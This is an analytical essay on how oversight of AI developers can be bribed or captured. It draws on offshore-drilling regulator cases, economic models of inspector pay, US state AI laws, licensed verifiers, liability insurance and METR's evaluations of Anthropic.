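# Designing AI oversight that works when the enforcers are captured or bribable

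## How AI oversight can be bought or captured

AI oversight means checking whether the companies that build and run artificial intelligence follow the rules they are subject to, and acting when they do not. Most of the rules are new. California, New York and Illinois have legislated on the most capable models since 2025, the European Union's AI Act covers the same models, and the United States restricts exports of the processors used to train them. All of these regimes depend on people to read incident reports, visit data centres, sign audits and bring cases. Those people can be influenced through their pay, career prospects, friends and bosses, and the companies they oversee are among the richest in the world.

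Economists describe oversight with three roles. The principal wants a rule kept, the agent has to keep it, and the monitor checks the agent and reports to the principal. When mandatory audits begin in Illinois in 2028, the state will be the principal, a company that trains large models will be the agent, and a private audit firm will be the monitor. An organization can also hold more than one role. An agency that monitors companies for the public is also the principal of its own inspectors. A remedy that works at one level, such as a second inspector who checks the first, may therefore do nothing one level up.

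### Bribery and capture

Bribery is a payment or favour to a monitor in exchange for a false or missing report, and both parties have reason to hide it. An institution is captured when it has come to serve those it oversees instead of the public. This can happen without illegal payments, and often without secrecy.

*How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture as a policy outcome that runs against the public interest and results from industry influence on policymakers. A regulator that makes mistakes without industry influence is therefore not captured, and neither is a legislature that a company persuades to pass a good law. The outcome can be a bad rule, patchy enforcement, or a badly designed institution, such as an agency with a mandate but no money. People debating AI often use the word more narrowly, for a pattern that the economist George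 Stigler described in 1971, in which established firms welcome strict rules because the rules keep competitors out. The paper's wider definition also covers firms that weaken a rule or prevent its enforcement.

The difference between bribery and capture matters for design. If an inspector takes a bribe to report a clean site, a backcheck (a second, unannounced measurement) can expose the lie, because there is a true figure to compare with the false one. A captured agency may never order the backcheck, or may fail to act on an accurate report.

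### Five places where oversight fails

Corruption or capture can affect an individual inspector, an audit firm, an agency, a whole government or the rule-maker. The Minerals Management Service, the branch of the US Interior Department that regulated offshore oil drilling until 2010, is a useful case because investigators examined its staff's emails and inspection records.

The Interior Department Office of Inspector General's *Island Operating Company, et al* (2010) describes an inspector who began negotiating a job in June 2008 with a contractor whose platforms he inspected. From October 2007 to May 2008, he had inspected the contractor's platforms 47 times and recorded 16 violations. After the talks began, he did four more inspections and recorded no violations, and in August he resigned to join the company. Federal prosecutors declined the case. A single inspector's record is often too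 short to show whether he is honest. This one could not have proved a corrupt bargain, because at his earlier rate of about one violation in three visits, he would have recorded none in four visits roughly a quarter of the time by chance.

Audit firms have a different weakness, because they depend on fees from clients they may have to criticize. Arthur Andersen audited the energy trader Enron until Enron's collapse in 2001, and also earned large consulting fees from the company. AI auditors may face social as well as financial pressure. One expert told Wei and colleagues that AI auditors speak at the same policy and standards events as the companies, and expected this to lead to some indirect influence.

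Staff of the Minerals Management Service office in Lake Charles, Louisiana, accepted meals, places in shooting contests and a trip to a college football game from people in the oil industry, which they regulated. Every employee in the Gulf region received annual ethics training, yet only one person reported any gifts on the disclosure forms for 2005 to 2009. "Obviously, we're all oil industry," the district manager told investigators. Inspectors and oil-company employees had grown up in the same towns and worked on the same platforms. When an oil-company employee asked one inspector by email whether he ever took bribes, he replied that he accepted gifts from "good friends that I wouldn't write up anyway". He later denied that any gift had affected his work. If the email is accurate, he would have been lenient with these friends without the gifts, so a ban on gifts would not have changed his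 inspection reports.

A case in the New Orleans office came closer to bribery. The regional supervisor took trips and other gifts worth about $6,678 from a drilling contractor, then improperly issued a letter that appeared integral to the contractor's effort to collect $90 million in insurance. He pleaded guilty to making a false statement because he had left gifts off a disclosure form, and he received a year's probation. Investigators also reviewed 556 files after a tip that company staff were filling in inspection forms for inspectors to sign, but they could not tell whether any of the forms were fraudulent.

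In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing eleven workers. Many observers saw the Minerals Management Service, which regulated offshore drilling, as the clearest recent case of capture. Capture's role in the disaster is less certain. Graham and Reilly (2011), who chaired the national commission on the spill, told Congress that political demand for lease revenue and industry pressure for quick permits had often pushed the agency to put both above safety. But they traced the blowout mainly to management failures at BP, Halliburton and Transocean, and found that the regulators lacked resources and technical expertise.

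The political scientist Christopher Carrigan is more doubtful, and points out in *Captured by Disaster?* (2014) that observers asked why the agency was captured far more often than they asked how far it was captured. The Regulatory Review's account of his earlier research, *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster* (2011), gives two reasons for his doubt: the worst misconduct was in the revenue-collection unit, which was separate from the safety regulators in both location and function, and the stronger influence was pressure from Congress, presidents and the public to produce energy. The Lake Charles findings count against the first reason, since the staff there were safety inspectors. The second stands, and it is the harder problem for anyone designing an oversight body, because an agency whose political superiors want production has reason to go easy on producers even if its staff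 accept no gifts.

Pressure of that kind can spread until a whole government acts together with its companies. This leads to common-cause capture, in which one source of pressure compromises several monitors at once because the inspector, the agency and the prosecutor all answer to the same people. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that the US administration halted oversight of Meta's alleged misuse of people's financial data, and that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to stay attractive to technology companies. Neither example involves a bribe. The officials may sincerely believe that what benefits the companies benefits the country, but their sincerity does not help an inspector who needs their cooperation.

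People can also influence those who write the rules, before there is anything to inspect. Two of the experts in the study by Wei and colleagues independently mentioned Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs who took a stake in the French AI company Mistral and lobbied for a provision in the EU AI Act that would have exempted the company from requirements. If such lobbying succeeds, even an honest inspector will be enforcing a weakened rule.

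### The evidence on industry influence over AI policy

Most of what researchers know about influence on AI policy concerns rule-makers. In January and February 2024, Wei and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in government, universities and civil society. Most of the experts were in the United States, and none then worked for a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed each expert a list of possible channels of influence and asked which ones mattered.

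Agenda-setting, which means steering which problems policymakers discuss and what measures they use to judge them, came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. For example, companies told officials that regulation would make the United States lose an AI race with China, and offered their own voluntary safety policies as the starting point for law. Experts in 13 interviews named advocacy, which includes lobbying and private meetings. Academic capture, where a company's funding and computing resources shape what researchers study, came up in ten interviews, and the selective release or withholding of information came up in nine. Experts in only four interviews described donations and gifts as an important channel at the time. The study excluded bribes from the discussion as less relevant to the United States.

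By a count of public records that Wei and colleagues cite, industry organisations hired 85% of the Washington lobbyists who worked on AI in 2023. Most of the experts feared that rules would be weak or absent, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. But most did not think that US policy on general-purpose AI was already captured. No general-purpose AI rules were being enforced in the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union at the time, so the experts had little to report about inspectors or auditors.

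Birhane and colleagues built a broader taxonomy, with 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories: direct influence on policy, conflicting involvement (such as officials who move to companies or own shares in them), market influence, elusion of law (which includes bribery), and influence on knowledge and public debate. They drew on existing literature and on weekly meetings in which seven experts discussed news stories about AI regulation over ten months. The team then tested and refined the taxonomy on 100 news articles, 25 from a collection shared among researchers and 75 from Reuters, and counted 249 instances of the mechanisms. Apart from attempts to frame public debate, the most frequent category was elusion of law, mostly by companies that disregarded privacy, copyright, labour or competition law or interpreted it in their own favour.

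The taxonomy is more useful as a checklist than as a measurement. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the articles in the researchers' own collection but in 3% of those from Reuters, so the totals depend heavily on who chose the articles. Two annotators coded each article separately, then settled their differences by discussion. They initially chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles out of 100 and had none in common for 35. Some mechanisms also fall outside the definition Wei and colleagues use, since a company can break copyright law without influencing any policymaker.

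To establish capture in the strict sense, a researcher would have to show that companies exerted influence, that the outcome harmed the public, and that the outcome would have been different without that influence. Interviews and press reports are mainly evidence of influence. The harm is debatable because the 17 interviews produced 14 different goals for AI regulation. Neither study has a comparison case to show what would have happened without the influence, and Birhane and colleagues state that their results do not address causal effects.

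SB 53, California's law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models), shows how hard it is to prove that lobbying changed a bill. An analysis for the California Legislature lists changes to SB 53, including a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million and the removal of contractors from whistleblower protections. Developers stood to gain from both. But the governor had vetoed a stricter bill the year before, and legislators may have softened this one to get it signed, regardless of what lobbyists asked for.

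### Chips, compute, hashes and signatures

Some proposals for oversight try to lean less on people and more on hardware and mathematics. Four terms recur in them.

AI chips are processors specialised for training and running AI models. Companies usually install them by the thousand in data centres, so a monitor has physical objects to count.

Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. The three American state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second without pause, would need about 116 days to perform that many.

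A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file of any size. Changing one letter of the file changes the hash completely, and with a good method nobody can find a second file with the same hash. A company can therefore publish the hash of a record today, keep the record secret, and prove later that the record has not been altered.

A digital signature is a code that only the holder of a secret key can create for a message and that anyone with the matching public key can check. It shows which key signed the message and that nobody has changed the text since, but not that the message is true.

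### Who checks, who pays and who can punish

Besides sharing a compute threshold, the three state laws all place their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and report serious safety incidents. Illinois also requires an independent audit, which, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes, California and New York do not. The table shows the rules as of December 2026, and its EU row covers only general-purpose models.

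| Rule | Status | Who checks | Who pays the checker | Who can punish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports | The state | Attorney General, up to $1 million |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The department | Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million; the office, for faulty disclosure statements |
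| Illinois SB 315 | Takes effect 1 January 2027; audits from 2028 | Private auditor; the state emergency management agency receives reports | The developer pays the auditor; large developers share the agency's costs | Attorney General, up to $1 million, then $3 million; the agency, for faulty disclosure statements |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025; power to fine since August 2026 | The European Commission's AI Office | The EU budget | The Commission, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
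| US chip export controls | In force, with frequent changes to the licensing rules | Bureau of Industry and Security, in the Commerce Department | The federal budget | The Bureau, by civil penalties; the Justice Department, by prosecution |

In California, most of the reporting happens out of public view. According to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, developers send incident reports and summaries of their internal risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, and the Attorney General enforces the penalties. The state may pass incident reports on to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that these reports are exempt from the state's public-records law. There are good reasons for the exemption, including trade secrets and security, but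 it also means that if an official suppressed an alarming report, a journalist could not obtain it by request.

New York's office will also receive confidential summaries of internal risk every three months. Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) explains that the office may write further reporting rules. The office decides whether to share reports with the Attorney General, who seeks the main penalties. If it chose not to share them, the Attorney General could have nothing to act on.

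Illinois has gone furthest towards separating AI auditors from the developers they audit. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, neither developer nor auditor may hold a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted copy of the audit within 30 days of receiving it. But the developer still picks and pays the auditor, who can lose a client by being strict. All large developers share the agency's own costs in proportion (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). A fee fixed by law comes in however strict the regulator is, which may be why Graham and Reilly wanted the offshore drilling industry to fund its regulator through fees. They also asked Congress to protect the head of the safety agency from politics with a fixed term.

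In every row, punishment is the step controlled by the fewest people. The large penalties in each state depend on one official, the Attorney General, and Wilson Sonsini notes that the Illinois and New York laws expressly bar private lawsuits. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, but only the Attorney General can pursue its civil penalties. A developer that won over the Attorney General's office in any of these states could escape punishment without winning over the auditor or the agency.

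### The competing answers

Economists who study auditing would keep human inspectors but change their incentives, by no longer letting the company under inspection choose or pay them. Engineers and computer scientists have proposed relying instead on evidence from the machines, such as signed messages from chips and records that a verifier can test by rerunning part of the work. An idea from arms control is to have rivals check each other, on the theory that a competitor or a hostile government is harder to bribe than a friendly inspector. Others would rely on insiders, who already know what a company has done and need a safe way to tell someone outside it. Sceptics doubt all of these approaches because they think no mechanism survives once the authority above it is captured.

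The disagreement depends on a few questions that evidence can at least narrow. One is whether better-designed audits still work where corruption is normal, which field experiments have tested directly. Another is whether inspectors can learn anything useful when the host government resists them. Confidence in machine evidence depends on how easily a company or state can forge it or keep its chips out of the system altogether. Even a well-proven finding needs someone willing to act on it, and that person may be hard to find if the government itself is captured.

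## The case for changing who chooses and pays the inspectors

Many economists think an inspector will stay honest as long as he would lose more on average by filing a false report than the company will pay him for it, so the way to clean up inspections is to change how inspectors are hired, paid and checked. George Stigler, better known for his account of capture, set out this argument with Gary Becker in 1974. They proposed paying enforcers more than they could earn elsewhere, so that losing the job over a bribe would hurt. In 1986 Jean Tirole modeled the corrupt bargain itself. In his model, a supervisor and a worker can agree in private on what the supervisor will tell their employer, and the employer has to set pay with that in mind. Economists have since treated a bribe as the price in a trade and looked for ways to prevent the trade.

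### What a false report costs the monitor

*Making Corruption Harder* (Ortner and Chassang, 2017) models cases such as a factory that can dump hazardous waste instead of paying to process it. The factory gains π by dumping. An inspector sees what happened and can either report it or destroy the evidence. A report leads to a prosecution that costs the factory k, which is more than it gained. The environmental agency never sees the dumping, but it has a probability q of discovering that a report was false, perhaps from a random recheck, a tip, or pollution that turns up later. The inspector then loses his wage w, which is the most he can lose.

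A lie therefore costs the inspector qw on average, and he takes a bribe only if it exceeds qw. Suppose that π is 10, k is 40 and q is 0.2. An inspector on a wage of 20 loses 4 on average by lying, so the factory can dump its waste, pay him a little over 4 and keep almost 6. To make dumping pointless, the agency has to raise the smallest bribe he would accept to 10, the factory's whole gain, which takes a wage of π/q, or 50. The model assumes the inspector would earn nothing in his next-best job, so the 50 is best read as a premium over what he could earn elsewhere.

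The required wage of 50 doesn't depend on the penalty, k, because a factory that bribes its inspector never pays it. Doubling k from 40 to 80 would leave the wage unchanged. The wage depends heavily on the chance of detection, however, and would have to be 500 if the agency discovered only one false report in fifty.

### Hiding the price

The agency can get the same deterrence for much less if the factory does not know what its inspector has at stake. Suppose the agency secretly pays 50 to a quarter of its inspectors and nothing to the rest, for an average of 12.5. If the factory offers a bribe just above 10, every inspector accepts, but the bribe uses up the factory's gain from dumping. If it offers almost nothing, three quarters of inspectors accept and the other quarter report it, so it has a one-in-four chance of losing 40, and this average loss of 10 also cancels the gain.

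Ortner and Chassang show that an even cheaper scheme exists. It still pays nothing to three quarters of inspectors, but pays the others different wages of up to 50. The share of inspectors who earn w or less is (k − π)/(k − qw), which here is 30/(40 − 0.2w). The table gives the factory's expected cost, including bribes and penalties, for three possible bribe offers.

| Bribe, just above | Accept when a quarter earn 50 | Expected cost | Accept under the cheapest scheme | Expected cost |
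|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 10 | 75% | 10 |
| 5 | 75% | 13.75 | 86% | 10 |
| 10 | 100% | 10 | 100% | 10 |

When a quarter of inspectors earn 50, a medium bribe leaves the factory worse off than deterrence requires, so the agency is overpaying. The cheapest scheme sets wages so that the factory exactly breaks even on every possible bribe. Its average wage is (π/q)[1 − ((k − π)/π) ln(k/(k − π))]. With these numbers, that is 50 × [1 − 3 ln(4/3)], or about 6.85.

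The saving arises because a briber who does not know the inspector's lowest price must either overpay or risk being refused and prosecuted. Some bribery attempts now fail, so the penalty k matters again, and raising it makes deterrence cheaper. Ortner and Chassang point to Operation Ampscam in New York City, in which police officers posed as inspectors of electrical installations and arrested contractors who tried to bribe them. A contractor with bad wiring could no longer assume that an inspector would accept the usual bribe.

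This works only while the factory doesn't know what bribe each inspector would accept. If inspectors could prove what they earned, the factory would pay almost nothing to those without a premium and 10 to the others. Under the scheme that pays 50 to a quarter of inspectors, dumping would then bring an average profit of 7.5. The factory couldn't rely on what inspectors said they earned, since a badly paid one gains by claiming the premium, but a payslip might reveal the truth. Ortner and Chassang therefore suggest varying the scrutiny instead of the wage. An agency could pay everyone 50 and recheck a fifth of the reports from a secret quarter of its inspectors, and no others. It would recheck only one report in twenty, and no inspector would have a document proving what bribe he would need. Secrecy is also harder to keep in a place like Lake Charles, where an inspector's old friends in the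 oil industry may have a good idea of what bribe he would accept without seeing his payslip.

Even at no risk, some inspectors would lie for a small sum and others would want a large one, so the factory already has to guess how big a bribe to offer. If most inspectors have few scruples, secret differences in pay still reduce crime. If strong scruples are more common than weak ones (a convex distribution, in the paper's terms), the agency does better to spend the same budget on equal pay, because cutting some inspectors' pay makes more of them bribable than raising others' pay protects from bribery. Nobody has measured how scruples are distributed among AI auditors.

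The agency also has to be honest. Once factories believe that some inspectors are expensive to bribe, the agency could save money by quietly paying none of them a premium. Ortner and Chassang suggest fixing the total budget in advance, which removes that temptation, but they accept that discretion over each inspector's pay leaves room for abuse. A captured agency can go further and stop rechecking, which makes q zero, so that no wage is high enough to deter bribery.

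Even an honest agency may find it hard to tell whether a reform has worked. Changing inspectors' incentives affects both how factories behave and what inspectors report, so total reports of violations can rise or fall whether violations themselves have risen or fallen. Ortner and Chassang propose a solution for cases where incentives already vary. The agency compares how often inspectors on different incentives report violations, then moves a little of its budget towards the incentives under which reports are more frequent. This requires many inspectors and factories. With only a handful of frontier AI developers, the agency would have very little data to compare.

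### The same sums for an AI auditor

In the model, the penalty is larger than the gain from breaking the rule. That is doubtful under the three American state laws, where a first violation costs at most $1 million. A developer that could save several million dollars by skipping a safety test would come out ahead even if its auditor reported it, so it would have no need to corrupt anyone. The European Union's maximum penalty is 3% of worldwide turnover, which is $300 million for a company with $10 billion in sales. Better auditor incentives help most where the penalty is large enough that a developer wants to avoid a bad report. Lawsuits and lost customers could add to the cost of such a report.

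Bad audits are also harder to detect in AI. An environmental agency can send a second person to resample a factory chimney. To recheck an AI safety audit, the state would need a second team with the same access and rare skills. The harm the audit was meant to prevent may also come years later or never occur.

The largest difference is that the principal pays the monitor in the model, whereas in Illinois the developer will. Suppose an audit firm would lose 50 if the state caught it in a false report, again with a probability of 0.2, so that lying costs it 10 on average. Suppose also that a strict report carries an even chance of losing future work worth 40 from the same client, so that honesty costs it 20 on average. The firm then has reason to go easy on the client even without a bribe. The Illinois ban on pay that depends on the result does not help, because the client never has to promise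 anything. The obvious remedy is for someone else to choose and pay the auditor, which economists tried with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat.

Auditors and their clients also need to agree on what an AI audit is. A 2026 proposal would create a scale of AI Assurance Levels, stating what auditors can and cannot conclude from an audit of a given depth. Level 1 would be the baseline for frontier AI, and level 2 a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Auditors would examine the developer's whole organisation, including its information security, how it makes safety decisions, and the models it uses only internally. The scale would make it harder for a developer to buy a shallow audit and present it as a deep one. The developer could still pick the most obliging audit firm at any level, and the proposal lists credible oversight of the auditors among the conditions for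 success.

Even groups that campaign for audits can face questions about their funding. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy at OpenAI, launched the nonprofit AVERI in January 2026 to promote independent audits of frontier models. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (2026) lists funders including charitable foundations, the AI Underwriting Company and the nonprofit Fathom, as well as donations from current and former staff of frontier AI companies, but not from their executives. Brundage expects that business customers may come to demand audits before they buy a model. Auditors would then have clients who want to know about a model's problems, which has rarely been the case.

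### Licensed private regulators

Another proposal, called regulatory markets, would license the auditors themselves. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield has developed it with Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that governments do not know enough about frontier models to write detailed technical rules, and that leaving the job to industry lets companies decide how much risk the public should bear. In a regulatory market, the government sets outcomes and licenses several private regulators to achieve them. Each developer must hire one of these regulators, and is in good standing with the state as long as it satisfies that regulator.

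The government might require, for example, that a model not make it easier for a terrorist group to develop a biological weapon than existing methods do. A private regulator would turn that requirement into specific tests and run them on its clients' models. If its methods failed to achieve the required outcome, the government could suspend or withdraw its licence. Hadfield wants several regulators to compete, partly so that they invest in better tests and partly so that the government could close one down without leaving developers with no regulator.

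Hadfield expects some capture under this system too, but she claims it is probably no more likely than with a public regulator, and may well be less likely. Public officials face pressure from campaign money, job offers from industry and budgets that politicians control. A private regulator wants to please its clients, but it would lose its whole business if the government found that it had accepted bribes or missed its targets. It could also pay for expertise out of its revenue, which would make it harder to mislead.

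Hadfield compares the system to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that writes rules for American securities brokers and can fine or expel them. The Securities and Exchange Commission supervises it. The comparison supports only part of her case, because FINRA has no competitors that its members could choose instead and, as she notes, the Commission does not judge it by outcomes.

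Private regulators of this kind are now usually called independent verification organisations. Dean Ball, who likens the arrangement to bank supervision, has proposed a voluntary version in which developers that opt in gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. Fathom turned his idea into model legislation. Hadfield and Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argue for independence and revocable licences in *What Markets Can and Can't Do for AI Governance*. The verifier would design and run the tests itself, and the state could revoke its licence if its plan proved misleading, it lost its independence, or its methods became obsolete.

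*The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom op-ed in the Washington Examiner, compares verification to an independent crash test and argues that the laws of California, New York and Illinois leave developers to assess themselves. That criticism is fair for California and New York but less so for Illinois, whose law includes outside audits.

AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes several versions of the idea that legislators have taken up. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the US House of Representatives in July 2026, would require the largest frontier developers to hire licensed verifiers that report to federal overseers. It had not become law by early December. California's SB 813 would have shielded developers from lawsuits if they met the standards of an accredited private body, but it failed. Connecticut has gone furthest. Its pilot scheme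 lets the state approve up to five verifiers, whose certificates would help a company in court but not fully protect it. An Ohio bill would have courts presume that a verified developer took reasonable care unless the other side showed otherwise.

The essay objects that in all of these schemes the developer would typically choose and pay its verifier, so a verifier that set high standards would risk losing work to one that did not. The threat of losing its licence encourages high standards, and the bribery model gives a rough idea of how strongly. A licence may be worth a great deal, which makes w large, but the verifier's expected loss is still qw, where q is the chance that the government discovers a bad certificate. Hadfield accepts this dependence on the government when she writes that the system's integrity "rests entirely on the capacity of government to regulate" the private regulators.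 She thinks this would be easier than regulating developers directly, since there would be fewer firms to watch and they would have to hand over whatever data the government asked for.

Having several verifiers makes it easier for the government to withdraw a licence from one, but it also lets an unhappy developer switch to another. Hadfield wants developers to be able to take their data with them when they switch so that verifiers have to compete, but this would also make it easier to leave a strict verifier. There are so few frontier developers that losing a single client could remove a large part of a verifier's income. The state could keep the technical competition and remove most of the conflict of interest by assigning verifiers to developers and paying them from a common fund, but none of these bills is built around that approach.

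### Rewarding good oversight when nothing goes wrong

Private regulators may also be lazy without being corrupt, since good tests cost money and a bad regulator can look much like a good one. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model of 50 private regulators and 50 AI companies to study how a government should pay the regulators. A regulator can invest in high-quality tests, which catch unsafe development with some probability, or spend nothing and catch none. Each company sees how good its regulator is before deciding whether to develop safely. A careless company tends to beat a careful one to market, but it risks a disaster and has to slow down if its regulator catches it. Over time, regulators and companies copy the strategies that earn more.

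Paying every regulator a flat fee changes nothing, because the bad ones keep more of it. Paying a bounty for each unsafe company a regulator catches undermines itself. Companies that face a good regulator behave safely, which leaves the regulator with nothing to catch and no income. It then stops investing in detection, and the companies become careless again. Bova and colleagues recommend "vigilant incentives", under which the government pays every regulator by default but withholds the money when it finds that a regulator has missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected.

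If good tests cost 1 and companies are safe only when someone is watching, a good regulator loses 1 under a bounty, while a lazy one breaks even. With a vigilant payment of g, the good regulator earns g − 1, and the lazy one earns nothing if the government discovers every miss, so good tests are worth running whenever g is above 1. If the government discovered only one miss in five, g would have to exceed 5. As with qw for the factory inspector, the result depends on the stake multiplied by the chance of discovery.

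Bova and colleagues found that regulatory markets balanced risk against overregulation much better than direct government regulation when the dangers were uncertain. They advise against very generous payments in most cases, since these can slow companies down when the risks are low. Their results come from simulated firms, and they assume that the government pays as promised and can force every company to use a regulator, and that nobody takes bribes or shops around for a lenient regulator. They also found that paying auditors for each violation can leave nobody willing to do the work once companies comply. Ortner and Chassang found that rewarding a monitor for reporting a violation makes him more expensive to bribe, but if the reward is too large he will report innocent companies as well.

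### Insurers as inspectors

AI Frontiers proposes letting developers choose their assessor but making the assessor pay for its mistakes. The law would require developers to carry liability insurance, and an insurer that was too lenient with a dangerous company would lose its own capital when claims came in. Unlike licensing, this would not depend on an official detecting a false certificate, because victims' lawsuits would impose the loss on whoever issued it. A developer would gain little by courting its insurer for a low premium if the insurer expected to pay for any accident.

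Insurers may also care more about safety than their customers do. A post from LawAI, a legal research institute, gives the example of a fire-resistant house, which also protects the neighbours' houses. The owner has little reason to pay for the neighbours' protection, but a company that insures most of the street saves money on every house that does not burn. The comparison fits AI less well because the victims of an AI accident may not be customers of the same insurer, which would then have to cover their losses only if they could sue and win.

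Hadfield and Freedman argue that insurance cannot come first, because insurers need to know who is liable for what before they can price a policy, and only governments and courts can settle that. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers also cannot tell which models their customers run, or whether the safety controls those customers describe exist. The market for insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature. Insurers learned to price the risk, but they did not learn how to reduce it and never developed the means to check customers' claims about their own security.

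Some large insurers are reluctant to cover AI. AIG, Great American and WR Berkley have asked the US authorities for permission to limit what they pay for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*, and a fourth insurer, Mosaic, called the technology too much of a "black box". The damages in dispute so far are small compared with the catastrophes that frontier laws address. Wolf River Electric, a solar installer, sued Google for $110 million over false search results that it said had cost it $24 million in sales. An insurer with $1 billion of capital could pay an award of that size. But it would bear at most 1% of the damage from a $100 billion disaster, so its incentive to prevent one would be weak. Mandatory insurance is therefore better suited to frequent, medium-sized harms than to the rare ones that worry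 legislators most.

### Who can dismiss the auditor today

Until such laws take effect, a developer mostly decides whether to let outsiders inspect it. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, access close to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic also named SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators. The table compares this arrangement with the Illinois law and the two main proposals.

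| Arrangement | Who picks the auditor | Who pays | Who can end the arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315, audits from 2028 | The developer | The developer, with no pay that depends on the result | The developer, by hiring another firm |
| METR inside Anthropic, 2026 | Anthropic | No fee for the November assessment; Anthropic supplied free use of its models | Anthropic |
| Licensed verifiers | Typically the developer, from a list of licence holders | Typically the developer | The developer, by switching; the government, by revoking the licence |
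| Mandatory insurance | The developer, among willing insurers | The developer, through premiums | Either side, but the developer must find new cover |

In every row of the table, the developer chooses the inspector. METR has avoided the dependence on fees that is a problem for ordinary auditors, but it needs the company's permission to see anything worth reporting, and its agreements give the company some control over what METR publishes. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers the August report, discloses that Anthropic could veto publication and redact any part of the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions. However, the review was based on Anthropic's own report, so it contained little that Anthropic hadn't expected METR to see.

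METR had much deeper access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to the summary in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

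Readers have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact anything that was not public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

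Anthropic's reason may well be sound, since a guide to faster AI research would be valuable to its competitors. But an outsider cannot tell whether a redaction protects a trade secret or the company's reputation, and here the company being assessed chose what to redact. A law could give that choice to someone else, or let a second evaluator read the full version and check whether the cuts were necessary. The same problem will arise in Illinois, which requires developers to publish their audits in redacted form.

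The access still produced findings that the public would not otherwise have had. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company's central estimate in the private version that METR read was just under two, and the company thought it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Evidently, an evaluator that depends on a company can still contradict it in public.

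It is harder to know how often METR holds back. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, and an evaluator who didn't disclose this pressure would still face it. Redactions do not always matter as much as they did in November. After a pilot earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, apart from cases noted in the text, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

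The prospect of a job with a client can influence an auditor, just as payment can. One member of METR's team discussed a role at Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. The offshore inspector who negotiated with a contractor while inspecting its platforms was in a similar position, but METR disclosed the talks and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work. A law could go further and bar auditors from joining a client for a year or two, though this would make recruiting auditors somewhat harder, since few people have the skills and most of the employers who want them are AI companies.

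Anthropic also dropped one of METR's planned checks midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion on it. METR had intended to examine how the company divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safe. METR could tell the public about the change, but it had no legal power to demand the figures.

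## The case for relying on evidence from the machines

METR had to ask Anthropic how it divided its computing power, because only Anthropic had the figures. Many engineers would like inspectors to depend less on a company's cooperation. They propose that data centres automatically produce records while the chips are working, in a form that lets an outsider detect any later change to them.

The main attraction of evidence from the machines is that a company has less time to corrupt it. A company can approach an inspector at any point before he files his report, when it may already know what he has found. But if its data centre sends out hashes of its records every minute, then to hide in June something it did in March, the company would have had to falsify the record in March, without knowing which records anyone would later check.

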